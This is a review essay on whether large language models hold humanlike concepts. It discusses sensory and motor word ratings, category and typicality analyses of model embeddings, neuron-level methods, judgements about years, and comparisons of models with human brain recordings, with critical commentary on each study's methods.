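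Comparing ratings one scale at a time can miss how a word's properties combine. Pasta and roses both smell, but pasta is more like noodles than like roses because it also looks and tastes like noodles. Xu and colleagues therefore also used RSA to compare the distances between words. For the two OpenAI models, the match with people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the Glasgow scales, but about 0.21 lower for movement. For the two Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both, with no reliable difference between the senses and movement. Poor agreement on movement is the firmer result, since the size of the drop for the senses depends on the model and the measure.

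### Words that children learn early

A newer study complicates the contrast between emotion and the body. In *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts*, Hagihara and Miyazawa (2026) asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1 to rate 695 words on 21 scales. The words came from a checklist that parents use to report which words their children know.

All four models' ratings correlated with people's above 0.82 on concreteness, on how easily a word brings an image to mind, and on how easily a human body can interact with the thing it names, but below 0.45 on arousal. When the researchers grouped the scales by how well the models did, touch was among the better ones, while two scales for feelings, arousal and dominance, were among the worst, along with the scales for the head and torso.

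The models did poorly at rating how much a word sounds like what it means, as "zigzag" does. One explanation is that people say the word aloud before rating it, which these models couldn't do. The models also gave nearly all grammatical words the lowest ratings for concreteness, whereas people rated "in" as more concrete than "because".

A model's concreteness ratings can agree closely with people's overall and still differ in a consistent direction. In *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024), GPT-4o's ratings of 62,889 expressions correlated with people's at about 0.8, close to the estimated maximum of 0.84. But of the ten expressions on which they differed most, GPT-4o rated nine as more abstract than people did, including "sit on the fence" and "hold water". People may have been picturing the literal meanings of these idioms.

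Hagihara and Miyazawa also checked whether the models' ratings would lead a researcher to the same conclusions as people's. They correlated the ratings on each scale with the age at which half of children say a word. Children tend to learn words associated with babies earlier, and this correlation was −0.29 with human ratings and −0.52 with GPT-4o's. Across the 21 scales, ratings from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini exaggerated such links, while neither Llama model's ratings reliably did. A psychologist who used GPT-4o's ratings in place of people's would overstate how much these properties matter for learning words.

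The researchers suggest that the human ratings may be the problem, since noise in them weakens their correlation with anything else. This could explain why a link looks stronger with a model's steadier ratings, but not why the two GPT models' arousal ratings correlated with the age of learning in opposite directions. The correlation was −0.25 for GPT-4o and +0.25 for GPT-4o-mini, while for the human ratings it was close to zero (−0.03). Showing the models between 10% and 50% of the human ratings beforehand brought no clear improvement.

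### Colours, notes and tastes

Rating how strongly people see a thing is different from knowing how it looks. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing that knowledge by asking GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how similar two sensations are. The models received the sensations as text, such as the code that web pages use for a colour, along with three example ratings from people.

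| Sensation | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre (the sound of an instrument) | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

For pitch and consonants, the researchers also split the human participants into halves and compared their ratings. The halves correlated at 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants, so GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Western listeners find two notes an octave apart especially alike, and the models' similarity ratings also jumped at that interval.

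The high scores for pitch, loudness and colour need careful interpretation, because all three can be described with numbers. A colour code gives the amounts of red, green and blue light in a colour, so a model can judge two colours partly by comparing digits. The words "oboe" and "quinine" contain no such clue, and agreement was much lower for timbre and taste. GPT-4 explained its pitch ratings by referring to octaves and frequency ratios. This is real knowledge about human hearing, but it is also written down in music textbooks.

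In a second experiment, people and models named 330 colours in English or Russian. Russian has separate everyday words for dark blue and light blue, and GPT-4 used each of them for a large group of colours, as Russian speakers do. But it sometimes differed from people. In English, for example, its usual name for 46 of the colours was "turquoise", compared with 15 for people.

### How much can text teach about the senses?

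The best-known evidence that direct experience isn't always necessary for understanding a concept comes from people who have been blind from birth. Xu and colleagues cite several studies in which blind people's understanding of colour resembles that of sighted people. They presumably learned much of it through language. But blind people still touch, hear and move among the things that others describe. Touch also overlaps with sight, since things that people experience strongly by touch in the Lancaster ratings tend to be things they also see. A model trained only on text is therefore a purer test of what language can teach.

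The strongest case for text comes from Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*. They collected new ratings of Chinese words on the same 11 senses and movements, then fitted a simple formula to predict a word's rating from its static embedding, which came from Chinese web pages and news. They fitted the formula on nine-tenths of the words and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had a prediction for each of 2,859 words.

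The predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.62 on average. The new human ratings correlated about as strongly with those from an earlier Chinese study, at 0.623 on average for the words both studies included. The sets of words differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of what people agree on in these ratings can be recovered from text. The distances between words also matched, at 0.54.

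Text was most informative about sight (0.78) and least about taste (0.39), perhaps partly because people have fewer words for tastes and smells. Another reason is that more than 80% of the words scored below 1 out of 5 on taste and on smell, so there was little variation by which a formula could rank them. In a typical error, the formula predicted a taste rating of 3.0 for "breakfast", which people rated 4.5.

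This result is compatible with the poor ratings from GPT-3.5 and PaLM, because Chen and colleagues used human ratings to find the relevant information in the embeddings, while a model answering a question has to use that information without such guidance. Some of the models' failures on the senses could therefore be failures to use what they had learned.

Xu and colleagues give several reasons to think that text still isn't enough. A person can smell a flower, touch its petals and see its colour all at once, but descriptions of these sensations are scattered across text. Writers may rarely describe movements that every reader can already make. They also point to people with damage to brain areas that control movement, who have trouble with action words. Finally, learning from text is very inefficient, since a person would need about 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text.

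The last point is a weak reason to think that a model lacks the concept, because it concerns how the model learns rather than what it ends up knowing. The evidence from brain damage is stronger but mixed, since some patients who have lost motor abilities still know what a hammer is for. Together, the findings suggest that text carries a good deal of coarse information about the senses, especially sight, and that having a body adds to it, but they don't establish that a body is necessary.

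### Does training on images help?

Images might fill some of the gaps that text leaves. Xu and colleagues tested this by comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Gemini with PaLM. They first used the human ratings to measure how closely each of the 18 scales was related to sight. Imageability was closely related (0.69) and taste hardly at all (0.01). GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales closest to sight, and this relation accounted for 70% of the differences in improvement between scales. For Gemini's improvement over PaLM, the figure was 26%.

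Studdiford and colleagues found no such benefit with their similarity questions. In their regression, image-trained models had an R² about 0.10 lower, although this estimate was based on few models and was only twice its standard error.

The two studies measured different things. One used ratings of how strongly people see, hear or handle what a word names, for thousands of words, including abstract ones like "justice". The other used similarity questions about 128 objects. Images could teach a model that mountains are highly visible without changing its answer on whether a lion is more like a bear or a banjo. However, people in the similarity study had judged photographs, which should have favoured models that had learned from images.

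A bigger problem is that GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than its ability to take images, as Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*. They compared GPT-4 with GPT-4o, which is probably of similar size and also takes sound and video, on 3,611 Lancaster words. GPT-4o's ratings were no closer to people's. Since GPT-4 already took images, this shows only that adding sound and video brought no visible gain.

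The best argument for an effect of images is that a general improvement wouldn't obviously be largest on the scales closest to sight, though better learning from text could produce the same pattern. Chen and colleagues could predict sight better than any other sense from text, so a model that extracts more from its text might well improve most there. Marjieh and colleagues also found that GPT-4's advantage over the two earlier models was no larger for colour (0.15) than for pitch or taste (0.16 each).

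Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, performed comparably to GPT-4. Both Llama 3.1 models, also text-only, did very well on concreteness and imageability, two of the scales closest to sight. The larger one did badly on the sight scale itself, but the smaller one didn't, so a lack of images is unlikely to explain the larger model's poor result.

The fairest comparison uses pairs of models that differ mainly in whether they received extra training on images. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, tested such pairs on written questions about which things belong to which categories. The image-trained models often answered better because the training helped them use their knowledge of the categories, which was not significantly different from that of the other models.

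Training on images can also make models worse. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) reports that earlier attempts to add images to small language models mostly failed to beat the standard versions. Some models lost language ability because picture captions are poor material for learning language. Something similar might explain the lower scores in Studdiford and colleagues' regression.

The evidence so far suggests that images can help a model on some questions but aren't needed for the gains that Xu and colleagues found. A better test would be to train the same model with and without images, then have both versions rate words on the Glasgow and Lancaster scales.

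### What the ratings leave open

Both sets of norms are free to download, so the models' training data may have included the ratings. This casts more doubt on the high scores than on the low ones. GPT-4 did best on valence and concreteness, for which large collections of human ratings had been public for about a decade. But a model that had memorised the Lancaster Norms should have done well on movement too.

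Xu and colleagues repeated some of their tests with other norms. Most results held up, although Gemini's correlation for arousal fell from 0.66 to 0.15. Those norms were also public, so the check couldn't rule out memorised answers. The new human data on pitch and consonants are better evidence, as are the new Chinese ratings, which the embeddings couldn't have contained.

The norms are also averages of many people's ratings. In Hagihara and Miyazawa's study, a model's ratings varied less over ten attempts than human ratings did from person to person, so the models reproduced the average better than the disagreement between people. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may do better on movement.

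A rating also measures how strongly people experience something, not what the experience is like. A rose and lavender would probably receive nearly the same 11 ratings for the senses and movement. A model could reproduce all of them without any information about how the smells differ.

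## Reading concepts from a model's internal activity

When a model picks the wrong item or gives a strange rating, the error may come from how it handled the question rather than from its concepts. Many researchers therefore compare people's judgements with the model's activations instead of its answers. The model doesn't have to rate or choose anything, and its activations may contain distinctions that its answers don't show, such as the one Lepori and colleagues found between unlikely and impossible events.

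This approach works only for open models, and researchers have to choose which of a model's many internal numbers count as its concept of a robin. Researchers who made different choices have reached nearly opposite conclusions about how humanlike such concepts are.

### Which layer, which context, which neurons

Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and encodes each token with 8,192 numbers in every layer. The numbers in early layers mostly represent the word itself, while those in the last layers help predict the next token. After "This is a robin", the next token is probably a full stop, so the last layers' numbers for "robin" may represent the coming punctuation as much as the bird. Researchers often test every layer and report the one that best matches people. This inflates the score, because the highest of 80 noisy results is usually high partly by chance.

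The words around the concept matter too. "The bat hung from the roof of the cave" doesn't help a decoder model distinguish the animal from the baseball bat, because the model encodes "bat" before it reads "cave". Putting "cave" before "bat" fixes this, but the numbers for "bat" then also contain information about caves.

Researchers can use all of these numbers or only some. The cosine between two lists gives no special weight to the numbers that distinguish one animal from another, so if those are few, the rest can obscure the difference. Researchers can avoid this by selecting only the relevant neurons, the individual units inside each layer, but they then need a rule for deciding which neurons are relevant.

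### Human categories without human typicality

For each item, Shani and colleagues took the static embedding and the numbers from every layer when the model was given a sentence such as "This is a robin." If a model split a word into several tokens, they averaged the numbers for those tokens. Their human data come from three classic studies, published between 1973 and 1978, and cover 1,049 items in 34 categories such as furniture and birds.

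To test the categories, the researchers sorted each model's embeddings with k-means, which looks for groups whose members lie close to the group's centre. They set the number of groups to match the number of human categories, then compared the two groupings by adjusted mutual information (AMI). AMI measures how much knowing an item's group in one system helps predict its group in the other. Identical groupings score 1, and because AMI is corrected for chance, unrelated ones score about 0.

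The AMI at each model's best layer averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, an encoder with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat decoders a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that use only static embeddings, came close to the best layers of modern models. The figures for the language models' own static embeddings are less certain, because the paper's main text gives an average AMI of about 0.45, while its detailed results list 0.16 to 0.27 for BERT-large and almost zero for the largest Llama models.

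To measure typicality, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each item and its category name. If a model's concept of a bird resembles ours, "robin" should lie closer to "bird" than "penguin" does. With static embeddings, the correlation with human typicality ratings was below 0.2 for most decoders. It was 0.25 to 0.38 for BERT-large, depending on the dataset, and 0.35 to 0.44 for Word2Vec.

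Some of the decoders' weakness may come from splitting words. Llama models split the items into 2.2 tokens on average, and averaging the static embeddings of word fragments may tell us little about the word. Word2Vec avoids this problem by storing one embedding for the whole word. But splitting can't fully explain the weakness, because BERT matched people better than Google's Gemma models even though both average 1.65 tokens per item.

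### Do people trade efficiency for meaning?

Shani and colleagues' boldest claim is that models compress their concepts more efficiently than people do, while people preserve richer meaning. It rests on a score that adds up two costs of sorting items into groups:

L = complexity + β·distortion

Complexity is log₂N − (1/N)·Σ n·log₂n, where N is the number of items, n is the size of a group and the sum is over all groups. It measures, in bits, how much knowing an item's group narrows down which item it is, so it is zero when everything is in one group. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. The weight β, which the researchers set to 1, determines how much distortion counts towards the total. A low total means a good compromise between few groups and tight ones.

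Suppose a model places four animals on a line, with the robin at 0, the bat at 1, the penguin at 4 and the mouse at 5.

| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Birds (robin, penguin) and mammals (bat, mouse) | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Fliers (robin, bat) and non-fliers (penguin, mouse) | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Each animal alone | 2 | 0 | 2 |

K-means would split the animals into fliers and non-fliers. A zoologist would pick the biological grouping, but it has the worst total of the four.

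The real data showed the same pattern. The groups that k-means found in the models' embeddings had lower totals than the human categories, regardless of the number of groups. Shani and colleagues conclude that human concepts look inefficient because they preserve the nuance needed for flexible reasoning.

The example shows why this doesn't follow. The human data are category lists and ratings, which have no positions in space, so the distances have to come from a model's embeddings. Birds and mammals score badly in the table because this imaginary model puts robins next to bats, which isn't evidence of how people think of birds. K-means also chooses its groups to minimize distortion, so almost any grouping from another source, whether human or random, would have higher distortion on the same distances.

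The claim about richer meaning also contradicts the definition of the score. Shani and colleagues introduce distortion as a measure of the meaning that a grouping loses, so higher distortion in human categories would mean that they lose more meaning. Earlier research on compression also points against the claim. Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues, whose work the paper cites, found that human names for colours, animals and artefacts are close to efficient codes.

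As further support, Shani and colleagues report that a model's total had no clear relation to its score on MMLU, the set of exam questions (a correlation of −0.20). But this test covered only 13 models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.4.

People may still trade efficiency for usefulness. Grouping bats with mice rather than robins lets someone infer that bats suckle their young. To test the idea fairly, researchers could run k-means on positions derived from human similarity judgements, such as the SPoSE embedding of the THINGS objects. If people's named categories were also less efficient than the k-means clusters there, the gap would reflect a general difference between named categories and clusters, not a difference between people and models.

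### Concepts from definitions

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* uses a different way of finding the concept and reports much closer agreement with people. The researchers gave Llama 3 70B a task like using a dictionary in reverse. Each prompt began with example definitions, each followed by an arrow and the word defined. It ended with a new definition and an arrow, and the model had to supply the word. The researchers recorded the numbers for the final arrow in the second-last layer. By then the model has processed the whole definition, which makes clear which of the two meanings of "bat" is intended, and it is about to produce the concept's name.

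The model named 80% of the THINGS objects correctly after one example and 89% after 24. To check whether it was just copying, the researchers added an example that paired the definition being tested with a wrong label, such as a random letter. The model repeated the wrong label when this was the only example, but increasingly gave the right word as they added correct examples of other concepts.

The researchers then compared the numbers for the arrow with several kinds of human judgement:

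| Human judgement | Llama 3 70B | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of 999 word pairs (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Odd one out of three objects (accuracy) | 52.4% | 43.5% |
| Category of an object (accuracy) | 90.6% | 77.9% |

The odd-one-out result is the least impressive, because the model's score was only about 56% of the way from guessing to the noise ceiling. The model did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture, much as GPT-3.5 did in Du and colleagues' experiment.

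The researchers also predicted ratings within categories, such as the size of animals. They gave the model the two extremes, a whale and an ant, and drew a line between their representations. An animal's position along this line was its predicted size. Across 52 combinations of a category and a property, the median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82. A model couldn't order the members of a category this well if its concepts were only flat associations between items and category labels, as Shani and colleagues describe them.

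The definitions make the task easier, though. A dictionary entry for "robin" probably describes it as a small bird, which gives the category and often a few of the properties that people care about. FastText received only the word, so some of the advantage in the table may come from the information in the definitions. Averaging the FastText embeddings of the words in each definition would provide a useful comparison.

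### Finding the neurons for "cat"

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, looked for individual neurons that respond to a concept. For "cat", they used another language model to write sentences containing the word, half from stories and half factual. They recorded each neuron's activity on 400 of these sentences and on 1,000 sentences written for other concepts. They counted a neuron as an "expert" on cats if its activity separated the two sets well enough.

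The researchers measured the similarity of two concepts by dividing the number of experts they share by the number that belong to at least one of them. If "cat" has 100 experts, "dog" has 80 and they share 60, the similarity is 60/120, or 0.5.

They tested three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, against people's ratings of 1,000 word pairs. The correlation was 0.70 for the model with 70 million parameters, 0.77 for the one with a billion and 0.79 for the one with 12 billion, compared with 0.84 between people. In *ExpertLens*, an updated version of the study, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) report that models agree with people as closely as people agree with each other.

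The expert neurons also reflected how narrower concepts fit within broader ones. In the largest model, 42% of the expert neurons shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" were also expert neurons for "animal". For other categories, the share ranged from 32% for occupations to 76% for sports. When the researchers randomly assigned the broader words to unrelated concepts, the share was below 1%.

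As with the definitions, some of the human structure may come from the text that the researchers supplied. Sentences about cats and sentences about dogs both tend to mention fur, owners and vets, so neurons that respond to pets in general would count as experts on both animals. The ratings also mix similarity with association, such as the link between "coffee" and "cup", and shared topics predict association well. The 2026 version reports that the neurons also matched people better than sentence embeddings did, which partly addresses the problem because sentence embeddings also draw on the surrounding words.

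Even if an expert neuron responds to cats, the model may not use it to produce text about them. Fedzechkina and colleagues chose not to switch their experts on and off, because the effect depends on how many neurons are changed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, however, a small set of about 100 neurons was enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement.

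*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) used this kind of intervention to find which neurons a model's match with people depends on. The researchers gave people and models everyday scenarios about cause and effect, then disturbed different neurons in the models. The models had both abstract neurons and neurons tied to the content of particular scenarios, and the content-specific neurons accounted for a disproportionate share of the match. If concepts worked the same way, a model could agree with people because it has learned many particular facts about cats and dogs, with little help from a general concept of an animal.

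### Why the methods disagree

The three studies differ in almost every choice:

| What the model receives | Numbers compared | Human judgement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item alone, or "This is a robin." | All those for the item | Typicality | Mostly below 0.2 |
| Examples, a definition and an arrow | All those for the arrow | Similarity | 0.78 |
| 400 sentences about the concept | Neurons that respond to it | Similarity and association | 0.79 |

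The neuron study itself provides the best evidence that the extraction method matters. Fedzechkina and colleagues also compared the same human ratings with single-word embeddings from the last hidden layer of the same Pythia models. The correlation never exceeded 0.25, which on its own would suggest that these models barely share our concepts. Only the method differed, so the rise from 0.25 to 0.79 must come from the sentences, the selection of neurons or both.

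The single-word method puts decoders at the greatest disadvantage. A decoder's numbers for "robin" are used to predict what comes after it, and with almost nothing before the word, the decoder has little context for that prediction. BERT is trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, which favors encoding the word itself more. This could explain why BERT, a small, old encoder, did better than large modern decoders in Shani and colleagues' test. It would also weaken their suggestion that understanding language and generating it may need different kinds of model.

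Comparing items with the name of their category may also have lowered the typicality scores. In the neuron study, the word "vehicle" shared fewer experts with "motorcycle" than "bicycle" did. People rarely write "vehicle" where they could write "motorcycle", so the two words appear in somewhat different contexts. An item's distance from its category's name may therefore depend on how people use the name as well as on how typical the item is.

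However, the extraction method may not explain the whole conflict. Neither of the studies with high scores tested typicality, which is a finer judgement than similarity between words from across the dictionary. A model can score well on that kind of similarity by telling animals from tools. Researchers could settle this by applying the definitions and the expert neurons to Shani and colleagues' public typicality ratings. If the correlations stayed below 0.2, the models would really lack something that people have.

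Even a high score shows only that a researcher can get the information out of the model. The reverse-dictionary study acknowledges that models may not use these representations when they generate ordinary text.

### Abstract nouns

*The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (Iaia, Choksi and colleagues, 2025) used 40 German nouns that ranged from concrete to abstract but were fairly close in meaning. Forty German speakers picked the odd one out from all 9,880 possible triplets. The researchers derived distances between the nouns from these choices and used RSA to compare them with the distances between the nouns' static embeddings. The correlation was 0.53 for word2vec and 0.51 for FastText, but only 0.37 for BERT-large and 0.14 for GPT-2, a decoder from 2019.

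The researchers then tested how much of the match came from concreteness. They used several hundred other words to learn to predict embeddings from concreteness ratings, then subtracted the predicted part from the embeddings of the 40 nouns. The correlations with people fell by 20.6% on average. Removing word frequency, word length or spelling similarity reduced them by less than 8%.

Iaia and colleagues conclude that people and models converge on concreteness but not on other dimensions. They are right about concreteness, but about four-fifths of the match remained after they accounted for it, so people and models must also agree on something else, which the researchers didn't identify. They also picked the nouns from a group in which concreteness varied especially widely, which would make it look more important than it is among nouns in general. The low score for GPT-2 is weak evidence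 about how decoders handle abstract words, because the researchers used only the embeddings from before the first layer.

### Years as a test case

Time is also abstract, but anyone can calculate the true distance between two years. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues asked 12 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. Each model gave about a million ratings.

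The comparison with people rests on the Weber–Fechner law, which describes how differences seem smaller as quantities grow. Adding a kilogram to an empty bag is obvious, while adding it to a full suitcase is hard to notice. For time, Li and colleagues measured each year's distance from a "present" fixed at 2025 and took the logarithm. For two years i and j on the same side of 2025,

d(i, j) = | log|2025 − i| − log|2025 − j| |

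The years 2005 and 2015 are 20 and 10 years before 2025, so the distance between them is log 2, or 0.30 in base 10. The years 1615 and 1625 are 410 and 400 years before 2025, so the distance between them is only 0.01, and the recent ten-year gap counts almost 30 times as much.

This formula predicted most models' ratings better than two alternatives, one based on the size of the number and the other on how many digits differ. When the researchers replaced "year" with "number" in the prompt, the size of the number became the best predictor for most models. So the same digits led to different judgements depending on the concept named in the prompt.

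Li and colleagues then looked for the pattern inside the ten open models. Between 0.7% and 1.7% of the neurons they examined responded much more strongly to "Year: 1874" than to "Number: 1874". In the larger models, these neurons were least active for years near the present, and their activity rose roughly with the logarithm of the distance in either direction. In the Qwen models, the early layers mainly encoded the size of the number, and distance from the present emerged in the middle and later layers.

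The evidence that the models have a sense of the present is weaker than the formula suggests. The researchers fixed the reference year at 2025 because estimating it from the data generally gave results they couldn't interpret. They also used a separate method to find the period in which models distinguished neighbouring years most sharply, and the results pointed to 2010 for the largest Llama, 2020 for the largest Qwen and 2024 for GPT-4o. They compared the models with a general law of perception and didn't collect people's ratings of the same years.

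The training text may explain much of the pattern. Li and colleagues found a similar uneven spacing of years in embedding models, which they take as a sign that the text has this structure. People write far more about 2015 than about 1615, and almost nothing about 2415, so a model has plenty of material for telling recent years apart and very little for the distant past or future. The models also rated future years as more similar to one another than past years were, which is what we would expect if this explanation is right.

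### Why predicting text could produce human concepts

Human concepts shaped the text that models are trained on. For example, people describe both robins and sparrows as nesting, singing and laying eggs. A model that encodes the two birds similarly can use what it has learned about one to predict sentences about the other, without being told that both are birds.

Models seem to learn the broad groupings first. Shani and colleagues examined 57 versions of OLMo-7B saved during training. AMI with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps, then improved slowly. In the Pythia models, human-like similarity began to appear around step 4,000 of 143,000. The amount of training text also seems to matter. When Shani and colleagues translated their items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, larger models matched the human categories better, but not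 in English. Shani and colleagues suggest that only the larger models had seen enough text in those four languages.

This explains how a model could learn relations between concepts. According to conceptual role semantics, a theory close to the holists' view, a concept's meaning consists entirely of these relations and the concept's role in thinking. Those who think that concepts need grounding disagree. The similarity data can't show which side is right, because they measure only the relations.

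A more ambitious explanation is that any capable system will end up with much the same structure. Photographs of cats and sentences about cats both depend on cats, so systems that learn from either might come to represent similar relations between cats, dogs and lorries. Ramidi and Scharp use the name "Representational Alignment Hypothesis" for the claim that independently trained systems share such a structure. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the stronger claim that this shared structure reflects reality.

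In an experiment by Aho and colleagues that Ramidi and Scharp describe, a program had to match two new words to two new images. It was given only how similar each new word was to some familiar words, and how similar each new image was to the images for those words. It was right about 80% of the time with about 21 familiar concepts and about 90% of the time with 83, compared with 50% for guessing. The relations among words and the relations among images must share a good deal of structure.

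Better language models also resemble one another more. Among the 67 models in the reverse-dictionary study, those that named more than 70% of the concepts had similar structures, while those below 50% differed in many ways. Models whose structure was closer to Llama 3 70B's also tended to do better on a range of language and reasoning tests, with a correlation of 0.83. But a model that can't work out which word a definition describes will have poor information at the arrow, so some of this similarity only reflects the fact that good models succeed at the task. The models were also all decoders and were probably trained on much of the same web text.

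Ramidi and Scharp accept that systems share a structure but reject the Platonic conclusion. They suggest that the structure may come from the algorithms that produce embeddings, how human brains process information, or conditions on Earth. People wrote the sentences, took the photographs and chose what to record, so agreement between text and images can't show what a system would learn from data no human had shaped.

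For someone who wants a model to share human concepts, it would matter if models were converging on a structure that people don't share, but not if the structure were merely human or earthly. *The Grounding Gap* found signs of convergence away from people, since three leading models described abstract concepts more like one another than the way people did. If three such models agree that a case is urgent, their agreement is weaker evidence than that of three people, because the models may have the same non-human concept of urgency.

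## Comparing models with recordings of the human brain

Participants in brain-recording studies only have to look at a photograph or read a sentence, so they don't have to decide what "similar" means, as they would when answering a similarity question. Most studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Others use electrodes on the surface of the brain, which can track much faster changes in activity than fMRI can.

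### Two ways to compare a model with a brain

One design uses RSA and builds one of the two similarity matrices from brain scans. A cat and a dog count as similar if photographs of them produce similar patterns across the voxels of some brain region. Researchers can choose a region in advance, such as one that responds strongly to faces. They can also run a "searchlight" analysis, which calculates a separate score for a small sphere around every voxel.

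The other design uses regression to predict each voxel's response from the model's numbers for the same item:

predicted response = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

Here x₁ to xₚ are the model's numbers, and the weights w₁ to wₚ are different for every voxel. Researchers fit the weights on some of the items, predict the responses to the others, and correlate the predictions with the recordings. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 1,600 numbers per token, while the two experiments in one popular dataset have only 384 and 243 sentences. With more weights than sentences, the formula can fit the recordings perfectly and still predict new ones poorly. Most researchers therefore use ridge regression, which penalizes large weights.

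Regression can reweight the model's numbers freely, so it tests only whether the model contains the information needed to predict a voxel's activity. RSA also tests whether that information is as prominent in the model as in the brain.

### Photographs and the visual cortex

Du and colleagues used both designs to test the embeddings built from the triplet choices of people, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision. The recordings came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a collection of fMRI scans of people looking at photographs. The analysis of brain regions used scans from four participants. The researchers fitted a separate model for each dimension, such as "animal-related", to estimate each photograph's score on it, and then compared these estimates with the scans.

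| Embedding | RSA (searchlight) | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 60% | about 90% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | about 85% | nearly 100% |

Each percentage is a model embedding's score as a share of the human embedding's score, not the share of brain activity it explained. If the human embedding correlated with a region at 0.20, a model at 85% would correlate at 0.17. The difference between the columns suggests that GPT-3.5's dimensions contain most of the useful information in the human dimensions, but in different proportions.

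The human and Gemini embeddings matched the brain recordings better than GPT-3.5's did, particularly in areas that respond to faces, bodies or places. Du and colleagues take the match in these areas as evidence that the models share key aspects of human conceptual knowledge. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that interpretation. The study compared vision models, language models and combinations of the two with recordings from four people and six macaques, who saw the same 1,000 photographs. The pattern of results was very similar in both species, even though macaques have no language.

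A photograph's caption and the activity it evokes in a monkey's visual cortex both carry information about what is in the photograph, which is enough to partly predict one from the other. GPT-3.5's embedding could match activity in a person's visual cortex for the same reason. Such a match shows that the model's concepts reflect differences between visible things, but not that the concepts are specifically human.

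### Running the regression backwards

A model can also score well in a regression even when much of its activity resembles nothing in the brain, because the regression can give that activity weights near zero. Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar tested for this in image-recognition networks using a method they call *Reverse Predictivity*. They predicted the activity of neurons from the networks' units, as usual, and then predicted the activity of the units from the neurons.

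Their experiment concerns vision, not language. They recorded from macaques' inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the images included 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of thing, such as bears, cars and faces, against various backgrounds. Another 300 showed the same things in stylised forms, such as outlines and drawings.

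The networks that predicted the neurons' responses well explained about 50% of the variation in them, but these networks often contained units that the neurons couldn't predict. When the researchers used one monkey's neurons to predict another's, prediction worked about equally well in both directions. This makes it unlikely that noisy recordings alone caused the mismatch between networks and neurons.

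Suppose a network has ten units, of which five respond to the same properties as the neurons and five respond to some texture that the neurons ignore. The network could predict the neurons perfectly, while the neurons would explain only 50% of the variation in its units on average. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) combines the two figures into one score:

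BPI = 2·R_fwd·R_rev / (R_fwd + R_rev)

R_fwd and R_rev are the percentages explained in the forward and reverse directions. If they are 100% and 50%, the combined score is 67%, which is lower than the ordinary average of 75% because the formula penalises a large difference between the two.

The mismatch also seems to matter for behaviour. In a related experiment, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) found that the units best predicted by neurons were better than the worst-predicted units at predicting how well people and macaques told objects apart. Some unmatched units may still resemble activity in parts of the brain that the researchers didn't record.

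Other vision experiments have found differences between models with similar prediction scores. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes leading models that seemed equally good at predicting brain activity. Differences appeared when researchers used the models to create images meant to control how strongly neurons fired. These results don't show that language models have the same mismatch, but researchers who compare language models with brains usually only predict brain activity from the model, so their scores wouldn't reveal one.

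### Predicting brain responses to text

An influential 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings from people reading or listening to English. GPT-2 XL predicted the recordings best and accounted for all of the explainable variation in one dataset. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted the recordings better, which the researchers took as evidence that the brain works by prediction. Even untrained models, whose weights were still random, predicted the recordings surprisingly well.

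Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, reanalysed the same three datasets and traced much of this success to how the earlier study had divided the data. Schrimpf and colleagues had shuffled the items before splitting them, so some sentences from a passage could be used to fit the regression and others from the same passage to test it. Brain signals recorded close together in time resemble each other partly for reasons unrelated to the text. This resemblance can help a model predict the test signals, just as someone can guess Tuesday's temperature from Monday's and Wednesday's without knowing anything about the weather.

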